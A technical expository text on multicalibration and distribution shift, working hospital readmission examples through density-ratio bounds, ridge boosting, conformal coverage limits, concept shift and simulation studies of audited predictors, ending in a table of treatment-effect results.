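Kim and Kern's claim that multicalibration involves no trade-off between fairness and accuracy holds with unlimited data, because the true conditional mean passes every audit and every update lowers the squared error. With finite data, however, some updates fit noise.

Suppose the source hospital has 2,000 records for repairing its shrunken predictor, and the auditor splits each age group into 20 equal cells by something irrelevant, such as birthday. Fully correcting every cell replaces each prediction with its cell's average outcome in those records. This removes the predictor's excess error of 0.0016. The outcome variances in the two age groups are 0.09 and 0.21, so sampling noise in the 40 averages adds (20 × 0.09 + 20 × 0.21)/2,000 = 0.003, and the squared error rises by 0.0014 overall.

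Although predictions for individuals have become less accurate, the estimate for the target with 60% older patients has improved. Its typical error falls from 4 points to 1.4 because the noise largely cancels when we average over the cells in an age group.

Ye and Li observed such a conflict in simulations. Using more groups and finer prediction ranges improved calibration but could slightly raise overall squared error, especially when many cells were small. At its best stopping point, MCBoost had lower squared error than the uncorrected predictor but higher than ordinary boosting, which minimizes squared error alone.

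Early stopping limits the damage, because large systematic errors tend to disappear in the first rounds and later rounds increasingly fit noise. In the simulations, the best stopping point depended on the sum of the step sizes rather than the number of rounds, and it came later with larger samples. Choosing it by cross-validation worked well across settings. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds without improvement did slightly worse, because it required setting aside extra data for monitoring.

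Stopping training when cross-validated squared error is lowest can conflict with the stopping rule above, because the predictor may not yet have passed the audit. In that case the theorem gives no guarantee. An analyst who cares mainly about target averages therefore has reason to train a little longer than cross-validation suggests.

### Many targets, and the smallest possible variance for each

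Bruns-Smith and colleagues show that, in large samples, an estimator that protects against many targets can be as precise for each one as a method designed for that target alone.

For a single target with plenty of unlabelled records, the smallest variance that an estimate of the average outcome can have in large samples is

E[w(X)² · Var(Y | X)] / n

where n is the number of labelled source records. This is the semiparametric efficiency bound. It applies to well-behaved estimators when nobody assumes a particular form for how Y depends on X. In the hospital example with ratios 0.5 and 3, it equals 0.396/n, a standard error of 1.4 points for 2,000 records. That is the same as the error of the 40-cell predictor. Weighting the outcomes by the known ratio gives 1.6 points.

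Their method, ridge boosting, updates any initial predictor once. It regresses the predictor's residuals on a fixed set of features φ(x), with a penalty of λ times the squared size of the coefficients, and adds the fitted function to the predictor. A kernel allows infinitely many features. The audit class consists of the linear combinations of these features with coefficients of limited size.

The update brings the predictor closer to multiaccuracy. Along each principal direction of the features, it multiplies the violation on the fitting data by λ/(λ + s), where s is the mean square of the features in that direction. With λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.048 for s = 0.2 but 0.91 for s = 0.001, so violations mostly remain along directions in which the features vary little in the source. With d features, the violation in the population shrinks at a rate of about √(d/n).

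### Why one regression contains every set of weights

The efficiency result follows from an exact identity. Let S be the matrix of average products of the features in the source, t the vector of their averages in the target, and rᵢ the residual of record i under the initial predictor. The ridge coefficients are (S + λI)⁻¹ times the average of φ(Xᵢ) · rᵢ, where I is the identity matrix. Averaging the fitted correction over the target gives

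(1/n) Σ ŵ(Xᵢ) · rᵢ, with ŵ(x) = tᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹φ(x)

So the new predictor's target average equals the old predictor's target average plus a weighted average of the source residuals. This is the corrected estimate of Chernozhukov and colleagues, with ŵ as the estimated density ratio.

ŵ is a sensible estimate of the ratio w. It minimises the source average of u², minus twice the target average of u, plus the penalty, over functions u of the features. In the population, the first two terms equal E[(u − w)²] minus a constant, so minimising them brings u as close to w as possible. Automatic debiased machine learning estimates its weights this way, without a propensity model or a formula for w. The same holds for the general linear summaries discussed earlier, with their Riesz representers in place of w.

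In the hospital example, with the two age indicators as features and λ = 0.01, the update changes the predictions from 12% and 22% to 10.02% and 29.62%, which average 21.8% on the target. Correcting the initial estimate of 18% with the weights 0.4/0.81 = 0.494 and 0.6/0.21 = 2.857 gives the same result. The correction is 0.8 × 0.494 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 2.857 × 0.08 = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. Another target would have different weights but the same predictor, and the source hospital never computes any of these weights.

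### Conditions and confidence intervals

Efficiency needs several conditions. The density ratio has to belong to the kernel class and have a finite mean square. The outcome's variance given X must be bounded, and the initial predictor must converge to the true conditional mean. The product of two root-mean-square errors, that of the initial predictor and that of the implicit weights, must also shrink faster than 1/√n. If both shrink like n^(−0.3), then for 10,000 records each is about 0.06 and their product is 0.004, below 1/√n = 0.01. (The formal theorem as printed demands that the initial predictor's error alone shrink faster than 1/√n, which even a correctly specified linear regression doesn't achieve. The proof needs only the product.)

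The features must be fixed in advance. Bruns-Smith and colleagues give the example of the last layer of a pretrained language model. Density ratios that are linear in that layer's outputs can qualify, but some that would require retraining the model do not. Bruns-Smith and colleagues also sketch an extension to random forests, whose implicit weights approximate the density ratio too, and they leave open how best to choose λ.

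A single predictor is enough to compute the estimate, but its confidence interval also requires the target's weights, because the variance formula contains w². The formula for ŵ supplies these weights. The variance estimate in Bruns-Smith and colleagues' main theorem uses only the spread of the predictions and omits the noise in the outcomes. With 2,000 target patients in the hospital example, it would give a standard error of about 0.2 points instead of 1.4. The general formula they quote earlier in the paper includes the weighted residuals and is the one to use.

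They tested the method on simulated data with three correlated covariates, estimating an average slope in three target populations. The 95% intervals from ordinary kernel ridge regression contained the true value too rarely in all three. After one boosting step, coverage was good with about 300 records or more. When they applied the method to retirement income, the unboosted estimate fell by $11,000 between ages 65 and 89, while the boosted one was much flatter. One would expect less certainty at the highest ages because few people are that old. The boosted intervals widened slightly there, while the unboosted ones narrowed. Nobody knows the true profile, so we can't tell from this example which estimate is closer.

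### Double robustness without a second model

Analysts usually get a doubly robust estimate by fitting both an outcome model and weights. Han and Ding (2026) argue in *Imputation is all you need* that, for average treatment effects, an unpenalised least-squares regression on fixed features is doubly robust on its own. The main calculation comes from earlier work.

When λ = 0 in the formula for ŵ, the weighted source average of the features is SS⁻¹t = t, their average in the target. Statisticians call such weights balancing weights, and some methods construct them directly instead of estimating a propensity score. In the hospital example, the weights with λ = 0 equal the true density ratios. A penalty makes the balance only approximate: with λ = 0.01, the weighted shares are 39.5% and 57.1% instead of 40% and 60%.

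Double robustness follows from the projection. Let p be the least-squares predictor in the population, γ the true conditional mean, and w* the closest approximation to w among functions of the features. The error p − γ averages zero against every function of the features, including w*, so

E[w · (p − γ)] = E[(w − w*) · (p − γ)]

The bias vanishes if the features can express either γ or w. For the two targets in the example with attributes A and B, the group indicators could express w but not γ. For treatment effects, Han and Ding show that it is enough for the features to express one of these functions for the treated and the other for the untreated. If the features approximate both γ and w well enough as the sample grows, the estimate also reaches the efficiency bound.

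Robins and Ritov objected in 1997 that when outcomes depend on the covariates in arbitrarily complicated ways, only an estimate based on known sampling weights is safe. Han and Ding reply that the analyst can add the known weight as another feature, which makes w − w* zero. This puts the density ratio into the audit class, but it helps only when the analyst knows the ratio, as in a designed survey. A hospital preparing for unknown targets has to rely on its features being rich enough.

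Han and Ding caution that their exact results hold only for least squares on fixed features. They also warn that penalties, early stopping and incomplete optimisation may disturb the balance. They suggest that large neural networks trained on squared error may have much of the same weighting structure, but their argument is precise only for very wide networks whose features barely change during training. For other networks, an analyst can freeze the trained features and add a ridge step on the residuals.

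## What happens when the shift lies outside the class

Some target populations will have density ratios outside a hospital's audit class, however rich the class is. The predictor's average may still be close to the true average in those populations. How far off it can be depends on how far the ratio is from the class and how far the predictor is from the true conditional mean.

### The product of two distances

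Let γ(x) again be the true conditional mean, and measure the size of a function by its root mean square on the source, ‖f‖ = √E[f(X)²]. Take any weighted sum of audit functions, c = b₁c₁ + … + b_k c_k. The predictor's error on the target is then

E[w · (p − Y)] = E[c · (p − Y)] + E[(w − c) · (p − γ)]

In the last term γ can replace Y, because w − c depends only on X. Multiaccuracy limits the first term to a times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the second to the product of the two sizes, so

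|target average of p − target average of Y| ≤ a · (|b₁| + … + |b_k|) + ‖w − c‖ · ‖p − γ‖

When the tolerance is zero, the best c is the one closest to w. If both distances are 0.1, the error is at most one percentage point.

No bound smaller than this product holds in general. Suppose p passes the audit with tolerance zero, the class contains the constant 1, and p still differs from γ. Let M be the largest absolute value of γ − p, and consider the target with ratio w = 1 + (γ − p)/M. Since w is never negative and averages 1, it describes a possible population, in which people whose risks p underestimates are more common. The distance from w to the class is ‖γ − p‖/M, and the error on this target is ‖γ − p‖²/M, which equals the product. Every such p therefore has a target on which the bound is exact.

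### Two attributes that shift together

In the earlier example, the true rate is 0.7 when A = B and 0.3 otherwise. The constant prediction of 0.5 passes the audit over the four single-attribute groups but is 0.2 away from the true conditional mean.

In one target, A and B are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.8. Its density ratio is the product of one factor per attribute, which is 1.6 if the attribute equals 1 and 0.4 if it equals 0. The last column of the table gives the ratio for a second target, containing only people with A = B.

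| A | B | Ratio, independent target | Closest sum of group indicators | Remainder | Ratio, A = B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.56 | 2.2 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.2 | 0.36 | 2 |

The closest sum is negative in one cell, so it isn't the ratio of any population, but the bound still holds. The remainder has size 0.36, so the bound is 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072. The actual error is also 0.072, since the true average is 0.68 × 0.7 + 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.572 and the prediction is 0.5.

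On the second target, the closest sum is the constant 1, the remainder has size 1, and the error is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. As in the source, half of the people in this target have A = 1 and half have B = 1, so a table comparing the two populations one attribute at a time would show no difference despite this error.

So an audit that covers each attribute separately doesn't cover joint shifts. How much this matters depends on the size of the shifts and the number of attributes. If A and B each rise from 50% to only 60%, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, the remainder is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the error is 0.8 points. But many small shifts together can take a target as far from the class as one extreme shift. If ten independent attributes each rise from 50% to 60%, the remainder has size 0.28, and for thirty it has size 1.02.

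Adding the indicator of "A = 1 and B = 1" to the class solves the problem for two attributes, because every function on the four cells is then a weighted sum of indicators. With 20 binary attributes, covering all pairs takes 190 such indicators. Covering every joint shift involves about a million cells, most of which would be empty in any real dataset.

Coverage follows the same rule. The earlier prediction set covers 98% of people with A = B and 82% of everyone else, so its coverage is 8 points away from 90% in every cell. On the independent target, its coverage is therefore 90% + 0.36 × 8 points, or 92.9%. If the two coverage rates were swapped, it would be 87.1%.

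### How loose the published bound is

In their bound for estimates of a mean, Ye and Li multiply the ratio's distance by a fixed constant, rather than by the predictor's own error, and then add the weighting error. The constant is an upper bound on the root-mean-square size of both the predictions and the true conditional mean.

In the four-cell population, the smallest valid constant is 0.54. For the independent target, using the closest sum of indicators as the weights, the bound is 0.54 × 0.36 + 0.072 = 0.27, almost four times the actual error. The bound also doesn't shrink as the predictor improves. If p were the true conditional mean, the error would be zero on every target, but the bound would still be 0.27. For coverage, the constant is 1, so the bound allows an error of 36 points, while the actual error is 2.9 points.

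A fixed constant has the advantage that an analyst can know it in advance, whereas nobody observes ‖p − γ‖. The analyst can replace ‖p − γ‖ with the root-mean-square error on held-out source records, which is never smaller because squared error also includes the randomness of the outcomes. In the example, this error is 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18.

### Patients the source does not contain

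The product bound doesn't apply if the target contains a kind of patient that the source lacks. Suppose the source hospital treats only adults, and 10% of a target's patients are children. The source records contain no information about the children's readmission rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Assuming that outcomes given X are stable doesn't help, because the source has no outcome distribution for children to compare with.

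A predictor will still return a number for each child, for example by extending the trend among adults, but no audit on the source can check that number. The children can contribute up to 5 points to the target error if the number is 0.5, and up to 9 if it is 0.1.

If 10% of the target population are children, prediction sets that cover 90% of adults and no children cover only 81% of the target. The hospital could return the full range of outcomes for every child, which would raise coverage to 91% but give no information about these patients. Where possible, it is better to pool records from several source hospitals. Each kind of patient then needs to appear in the records of at least one of them, provided that the distribution of outcomes given X is the same everywhere.

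### Ratios without an upper limit

A ratio can also be finite everywhere but unbounded. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* gives the example of a covariate x that is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and has density −log x in the target. The ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0, but its mean square is 2, so the product bound still applies.

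*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) studies a harder case, the ratio 1/(2√x), whose mean square is infinite. Every bounded audit function is then an infinite mean-square distance from the ratio, so the product bound gives no guarantee. But few target patients lie where the ratio is very large. If the analyst clips the ratio at a level B of at least 1, replacing larger values with B, the source average of the part cut off is only 1/(4B).

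For outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1, this rescues the guarantee for means. If the audit class contains the clipped ratio divided by B, the target error is at most

B · a + 1/(4B)

Raising B lowers the second term and raises the first. The bound is smallest at B = 1/(2√a), where it equals √a. For a = 0.0001, this means clipping at 50, which keeps the error to at most one percentage point.

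Wang and Goel use clipping for prediction sets. Large ratios cause problems for these sets even when the two populations are nearly the same. Suppose 99% of a target population looks like the source and the other 1% comes from a region that contains one in 100,000 source patients. The ratio in that region is about 1,001. A calibration sample of 1,000 records usually includes nobody from the region, but when it includes one person, that person carries about half of the total weight. Ignoring the shift would lower coverage by at most one percentage point.

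The method fits the ratio by least squares over functions clipped at B. After clipping, the true ratio averages less than 1 on the source, and the shortfall equals the average amount cut off. The analyst can therefore estimate the shortfall from the fitted weights and raise the nominal coverage by that amount, plus an allowance for sampling error. With the ratio 1/(2√x) and B = 10, the shortfall is 2.5%, so an analyst who wants 90% coverage runs the method at 92.5%. Apart from sampling error, actual coverage then lies between 90% and 95% for most calibration samples. The number of records needed depends on B but not on how far the ratio exceeds B.

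This guarantee requires the candidate ratios to include the true one or a close approximation of it. The choice of B also matters in practice. In a test on wildlife-camera photographs, coverage fell well below the 80% target at B = 40 and B = 80.

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation* instead estimates the density ratio of the target to an equal mixture of source and target. This ratio is easier to estimate because it can't exceed 2. A formula then converts it to the target-to-source ratio, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the true target-to-source ratio is 60, the mixture ratio is 1.967, and an estimate of 1.95 converts back to 39. The method therefore truncates the estimate too, and its theory requires the target-to-source ratio to have a finite moment of some order above 2.

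### Why no method covers every shift

A method that protected against every reweighting would need no audit class. For prediction sets, it would need exact coverage at every x. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) adapted a lemma by Lei and Wasserman to show that, when the covariates are continuous and nothing is assumed about the distribution, only uninformative methods can guarantee coverage at or above the target level at every x, which is a weaker requirement than exact coverage.

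To see why, suppose a method is guaranteed to have at least 90% coverage at every x, but for patients in some region it returns an interval shorter than 20 days with probability 15%. Because the covariates are continuous, we can shrink the region until it holds one patient in a million. A sample of 1,000 records then has only a 0.1% chance of including anyone from it. Now change the population so that lengths of stay in this region are uniform between 0 and a million days. However unrealistic this population is, the guarantee must hold for it too, because the method makes no assumptions. Samples from the changed population nearly always look like samples from the original, so the method still returns a short interval for these patients with probability at least about 14.9%. Such an interval almost never contains the outcome, so coverage in the region is at most about 85%, below the guaranteed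 90%.

The same argument works for any finite length in place of 20 days. So at almost every x, a method that meets the guarantee must return a set of infinite total length with probability at least 90%. In classification, the set must include each possible label with probability at least 90%, so with ten possible diagnoses it contains at least nine on average.

The result doesn't apply to any value of x that has positive probability. In the four-cell population, the analyst can calibrate each cell separately if each has enough records.

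Weakening the coverage requirement helps surprisingly little. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) require coverage of at least 1 − α only for every group that makes up at least a share s of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for overall coverage of 1 − α · s, which is 99% when α and s are both 10%. Even if all the misses fall into one group with a 10% share, that group's miss rate is at most 10%.

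Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution when the covariates are continuous. No one can tell from a finite sample whether outcomes are random or depend on x in an extremely irregular way. If they depend on x in this way, the patients whose outcomes the sets miss form a group defined by x alone. If outcomes are normally distributed around their mean with constant spread, the intervals must on average be at least as wide as 99% intervals, which are 57% wider than 90% intervals. For groups with a share of 1%, they must be twice as wide as 90% intervals.

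Limiting the class of groups makes useful guarantees possible. Barber and colleagues show that their method, which gives each person the largest threshold of any group they belong to, produces nearly the best intervals of its kind if the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is well below s · n/(log n)². For n = 10,000 records and s = 10%, this bound is about 12, up to an unspecified constant. By comparison, the groups formed by dividing a space of five covariates with a flat boundary have dimension 6. If the dimension exceeds about 2n, the crude solution is again essentially the best possible.

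Estimates of means face a similar limit. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several impossibility results for the conditional mean and median, and *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) discusses yes-or-no outcomes. If no two patients share the same x, a population where everyone has probability 1/2 produces the same kind of data as one where each patient's outcome is fixed at 0 or 1 in an irregular pattern. A confidence interval for γ(x) must contain 0.5 in the first population and 0 or 1 in the second, so more data can't make it narrow. Without further assumptions, an analyst therefore can't show that the factor ‖p − γ‖ in the product bound is much smaller than the root-mean-square error on the source.

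Gupta and colleagues extend the result to calibration. Even with unlimited data, a recalibration method can guarantee calibration without assumptions about the distribution only if it produces at most countably many distinct scores. Sorting predictions into bins meets this condition, but fitting a smooth curve to the scores does not.

### What unlabelled target records reveal

A target hospital often has its patients' covariates long before it has their outcomes. From these covariates, the analyst can check whether the source lacks some kind of patient and can estimate the ratio. With 1,000 patients from the independent target, the estimated ratio for the first cell would be 2.56, with a standard error of about 0.06. The analyst could compute the estimated ratio's distance from the audit class, or add the ratio to the class and update the predictor. Adding it would put the target inside the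 class, but the analyst would first have to collect target data.

With many covariates the ratio is harder to estimate, and in the worst case estimating it is computationally infeasible. *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from cryptography. Let each source record be a random string of 200 bits. The target records either come from the same distribution or are strings that a pseudorandom generator expands from random 100-bit seeds. In the first case every ratio is 1. In the second, at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ strings ever occur, and each of those has a ratio of at least 2¹⁰⁰. If the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two cases from samples.

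Gopalan and colleagues therefore ask for weights that are accurate on average within each group of a chosen class. Giving every group the right total weight isn't enough. Suppose half of a group's source members have a true ratio of 3 and the other half have a ratio of 1, but an algorithm assigns them weights of 1 and 3, respectively. Both the true ratios and the assigned weights average 2 over the source members. But three quarters of the group's target members belong to the first half, so the average assigned weight over target members is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, even though the group is twice as common in the target as in the source.

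Their condition requires this average to lie between the group's overall ratio, here 2, and the average true ratio among its target members, here 2.5. They prove that multicalibrated weights satisfy it. The algorithm divides the population into parts, gives each part one weight, and ensures that this weight is also right for the members of every group within that part.

The guarantee still depends on the class of groups. If the target contains only people with A = B, giving everyone a weight of 1 meets the condition for all four single-attribute groups, even though the true ratio is 2 for people with A = B and 0 for everyone else.

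Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, gives a procedure for the next step, checking proposed weights against new target patients as they arrive. The analyst chooses in advance functions of the covariates and a tolerance for each. After every new patient, the procedure updates a confidence interval for each function's target average. It confirms balance once every interval lies entirely within the chosen tolerance of that function's weighted source average. The intervals are valid at all times simultaneously, so the analyst can stop as soon as this happens and still keep the probability of ever wrongly confirming balance below a chosen level.

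Choi stresses that such a confirmation holds only for the chosen functions. Suppose the target contains only people with A = B, and the analyst proposes no correction and monitors only the shares of people with A = 1 and with B = 1. The procedure can then correctly confirm balance on those shares while the estimate is off by 20 points. Also monitoring the share of people with A = B would expose the problem, since that share is 1 in the target and 0.5 in the source.

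Choi also proposes a check that doesn't depend on chosen functions. It multiplies the proposed weights of the target patients seen so far, and the product tends to grow if the weighted source is closer to the target than the unweighted source is. Growth can therefore indicate that the weights help, but not that they correct the whole shift. On the independent target, weights that correct for A and ignore B make the product grow by about 21% per patient, although they leave half of the shift uncorrected.

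### Concept shift

All these checks assume that outcomes given X are stable, and none of them tests that assumption. If the source hospital in the four-cell example had recorded A but not B, the average outcome in the source would be 0.5 for both values of A, so 0.5 would be the correct prediction given A. In the target containing only the A = B cells, A has the same distribution as in the source, but the average outcome is 0.7 for both values. The density ratio for A is therefore 1 everywhere and every balance check passes, but the estimate is 20 points too low.

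When B is recorded, this is a covariate shift outside the class, and unlabelled records could reveal it. If B is not recorded, the same change is a concept shift, and no analysis of the records of A can distinguish the shifted target from an unchanged one, because both would produce the same records.

Outcomes from the target population can reveal errors in the average prediction. The average residual of 100 randomly chosen target patients has a standard error of at most 5 points, so even this small sample would very probably expose a 20-point error, though it wouldn't show which groups the error affects.

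### Groups that depend on the outcome

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to concept shifts by letting the audit functions depend on the outcome as well as the covariates. The density ratio becomes w(x, y), the factor by which the combination of x and y is more common in the target. The identity from covariate shift still holds:

target average of 1{p(X) = v} · (Y − v) = E[w(X, Y) · 1{p(X) = v} · (Y − v)]

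A predictor multicalibrated over these ratios is therefore calibrated on each target they describe. As under covariate shift, relabelling its predictions can reduce its squared error on those targets only slightly.

Suppose half of the patients in every hospital are high-risk, with a readmission rate of 70%, and the rest have a rate of 30%. Staff add a billing flag to each record after discharge. The flag agrees with the outcome 90% of the time at hospital 1, 50% at hospital 2 and 10% at hospital 3. An analyst has equal numbers of records from hospitals 1 and 2. The best predictor for the pooled data uses the flag and assigns flagged high-risk patients an 84% chance of readmission.

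| Hospital | Flag agrees with outcome | True rate, flagged high-risk patients | Squared error, using the flag | Squared error, ignoring the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 90% | 95% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 2 (training) | 50% | 70% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 3 (new) | 10% | 21% | 0.36 | 0.21 |

A predictor that ignores the flag and returns 70% or 30% is calibrated at both training hospitals. It is also calibrated at hospital 3, which supplied no data. This is because the joint distribution of covariates and outcomes at hospital 3 equals twice hospital 2's minus hospital 1's, so hospital 3's density ratio lies in the span of the other two. Wu and colleagues prove that the functions over which a given predictor is multicalibrated form a linear space. If the predictor is calibrated on the source, this space is the span of the density ratios of all targets on which relabelling can't improve it.

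The guarantee is weaker than the one for covariate shift. At hospital 3, a predictor that used the flag in reverse would have a squared error of 0.08. Relabelling 70% and 30% can't produce such a predictor, and calibration doesn't require it. No single predictor can be the best for all three hospitals, because the true conditional mean differs between them.

Researchers in robust prediction call a predictor invariant if it uses a summary of the covariates for which the same prediction rule is best in every environment. Here the summary is the risk group and the environments are the hospitals. Wu and colleagues prove that invariance is equivalent to multicalibration on the pooled data over the environments' density ratios, and that a small violation of one implies a small violation of the other. The summary must not contain information that the prediction leaves out.

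A suitable predictor always exists when the audit functions depend only on X, because the true conditional mean passes every audit. If the functions depend on the outcome, a suitable predictor may not exist. Suppose two hospitals have the same mix of ages but readmission rates of 14% and 24%. Any predictor based on age alone has the same average prediction at both hospitals, but calibration would require averages of 14% at one and 24% at the other.

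The simplest impossible audit function is h(x, y) = y. Together with ordinary calibration, it requires

E[Y · (Y − v) | p(X) = v] = 0

For a calibrated predictor, the left-hand side is the variance of the outcome among people who receive the prediction v. The condition therefore holds only if the prediction determines the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, reweighting by y produces a target in which every patient comes back. No predictor can be calibrated on both the source and this target unless it perfectly predicts who will come back.

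An analyst therefore has to choose which concept shifts to guard against. Using fewer covariates protects against more of these shifts but lowers accuracy. A model that uses no covariates and predicts the overall rate for everybody stays calibrated on every target with the same overall rate. The choice also requires information that a single source may not provide. Wu and colleagues estimate the ratios from labelled records of several environments, using a model that predicts the environment from the covariates and outcome. When the records don't identify environments, Wu and colleagues treat cases with large prediction errors as a hidden minority population, which is only a guess about the future shift.

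Their algorithm regresses the outcome on the audit functions at each predicted value, then refits the predictor to the results. If the algorithm converges, the predictor is approximately multicalibrated. They prove convergence for some classes of label-dependent functions when the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. If the class contains h(x, y) = y, the algorithm returns the initial predictor unchanged.

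## Tests on constructed shifts

A researcher who constructs a shift knows its density ratio and can change its size or form while keeping everything else the same. Such experiments can show whether the error on a target increases with the distance between the target's density ratio and the audit class, as the product bound suggests. Because the researcher chooses the shifts, the experiments don't show whether real populations differ in the same ways.

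### Turnout in the 2014 midterm elections

Kim and Kern used survey data from the Pew Research Center. The source was 31,319 interviews with people who had opted in to online surveys, and the reference target was 20,000 records from high-quality surveys. The outcome was whether a person voted in the 2014 US midterm elections. The covariates were age, sex, education, ethnicity and census division.

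They fitted a propensity score σ between the two samples, then exaggerated the difference by raising its odds to a power q. The density ratio of the constructed target is proportional to

((1 − σ(x)) / σ(x))^q

At q = 0 there is no shift, and at q = 1 the shift is the estimated difference between the two samples. Before normalising, a person with weight 2 at q = 1 has weight 4 at q = 2 and 8 at q = 3.

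They repeated this with three models for σ: a logistic regression with linear terms, one that also had pairwise interactions, and a decision tree. The ratio is a product of one factor per covariate in the first model, has additional factors for pairs of covariates in the second, and is constant on each leaf in the third. Raising the odds to the power q changes the size of the shift but not its form, because it only multiplies the logistic coefficients by q and keeps the tree's leaves the same.

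Kim and Kern plotted the error of seven estimates against q.

| Estimate of turnout | What happened as the shift grew |
|---|---|
| Source average | Bias grew linearly under all three forms |
| Inverse propensity weighting | Nearly unbiased even at extreme shifts, but high variance, especially under the logistic forms |
| Weighting with trimmed propensity scores | Much lower variance, but more error at extreme shifts |
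| Random forest | Bias grew linearly, though slowly under the tree form |
| Random forest trained on weighted records | Less bias than the plain forest, but still considerable under the logistic forms |
| Random forest audited with ridge regression | Low error overall, competitive with weighting, and reasonable variance |
| Random forest audited with decision trees | Low error under the tree form, considerable error under the logistic forms |

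A simple calculation reproduces the high variance of weighting. If the logarithm of the weights at q = 1 is normally distributed in the source with standard deviation 0.7 (a made-up figure), the effective sample size is the number of records times exp(−0.49q²). For 31,319 records, that is about 19,000 at q = 1, 4,400 at q = 2 and 380 at q = 3. Trimming limits the largest weights, which removes much of this variance but ignores part of the shift.

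The forest trained on weighted records did worse than the ridge-audited forest, even though only the weighted forest used the target's covariates. Weighting the training records gives more influence to people who resemble the target population, but it doesn't make the forest's residuals average zero over that population.

The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that the audit class matters. Trees can approximate a logistic shift poorly. For example, if five independent yes-or-no attributes are each present in half of the source and 60% of the target, the best linear function of the attributes is a distance of 0.13 from the density ratio. The best tree that splits on only three of them is 0.30 away, because it does not use the other two. If the predictor is 0.2 from the true conditional mean, the product bound is 2.6 percentage points for the linear class and 6.1 for the tree.

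Suppose instead that people with all of the first three attributes double from 12.5% to 25% of the population, with no other change. The tree matches this ratio exactly, while the best linear function is 0.29 away. MCBoost adds up many trees, so later rounds could in principle pick up the attributes that the first tree left out, but in the voting study they evidently didn't pick up enough.

The plain forest already did fairly well on the tree-shaped shift, so the tree-audited forest's success there is less impressive than it looks. A forest averages many trees, so its errors probably tend to cancel over the regions that a single tree describes.

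The study's design is limited because only q = 1 corresponds to a difference estimated between two actual samples. Larger values shift the population further in the same direction, but a real population with a shift that large might also differ in other ways.

### Curved shifts and missing attributes

In the simulations of Ye and Li, the outcome was mostly linear in five normally distributed covariates, with a sine wave in X₁, a squared term in X₂ and a product of X₁ and X₂. Two binary attributes, gender and ethnicity, shifted the outcome by 0, −0.7, 0.8 or 0.5, depending on the combination. Ye and Li started from a linear model or a random forest and audited it with a constant, a linear regression or a decision tree.

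A constant auditor only shifts all predictions within a given range up or down by the same amount. It achieved little without a split by demographic group, and after a few rounds it tended to increase the overall squared error. Linear and tree auditors reduced bias and squared error much more. When Ye and Li split the data into the four demographic groups, even the constant auditor reduced group bias noticeably. Dividing the predictions into more ranges made little difference.

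Correcting each group's predictions by a constant barely improved a linear model that already included the group attributes, because that model's group averages were already right. The same corrections were effective when Ye and Li left the attributes out of the initial model.

When neither the auditor nor the split had access to the attributes, no auditor, including the tree, reduced group bias appreciably, because the other covariates didn't reveal which group a person belonged to. If the four groups are equally large, the best predictor that can't use the attributes includes the average group effect, 0.15, for everyone, so it is wrong by 0.15, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.35 in the four groups, or 0.5 on average. For a target that contains only one of these groups, the missing attributes turn a covariate shift into a concept shift, which auditing the remaining covariates can't correct.

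Ye and Li then tested shifts that they hadn't built into the audit. Some targets were subgroups, such as the 20% of people with the lowest product of X₁ and X₂. Others were reweightings, including one that favoured people near a chosen point and one proportional to exp(0.4X₂²), which favours large positive and negative values of X₂. They clipped the raw weights to between 0.1 and 10 before normalising. Without clipping, the density ratio for the last example would have an infinite mean square. The clipped and normalised ratio never exceeds about 5.7.

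Constant and linear auditors improved bias and squared error only slightly on these targets, while tree auditors improved both much more. For example, a linear auditor covers none of the shift created by reweighting by exp(0.4X₂²), because the weights are the same for X₂ and −X₂. The density ratio is therefore uncorrelated with every covariate, and its closest linear approximation is the constant 1.

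The resulting error can be large. The outcome contains the term −0.5(X₂² − 1), which averages zero in the source. In the clipped target, the average of X₂² rises from 1 to about 2.2, so the term averages −0.6. The best linear predictor omits this term and overestimates the target average by 0.6. It still passes a linear audit because its residuals are uncorrelated with all the covariates. A tree can detect this error by separating people with extreme values of X₂ from the rest.

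### Treatment effects

In simulations, Kern and colleagues estimated the effect of a treatment on each person. They modeled outcomes with two random forests, one for treated people and one for untreated people, and audited both on a small extra sample from the source. They then evaluated the estimates on targets with increasingly strong shifts, from 0 to 2 on their scale.

In the first simulation, the true effect was 3x₁ + 5x₂, and the shift made people with high x₁ and x₂ more common. These results are for the strongest shift, averaged over runs. Bias is the error in the average effect, and squared error is measured on individual effects.

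| Method | Bias, 500 training records | Squared error, 500 | Bias, 5,000 | Squared error, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two forests, no audit | 5.17 | 40.2 | 3.20 | 18.6 |
| Audited with ridge regression | 3.48 | 22.7 | 2.38 | 14.4 |
| Audited with trees | 3.58 | 37.4 | 2.62 | 19.8 |
| Two forests reweighted to the target | 1.69 | 24.5 | 1.70 | 14.3 |
| Causal forest | 6.88 | 54.0 | 2.63 | 10.4 |

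(A causal forest is a random forest designed to estimate treatment effects directly.)

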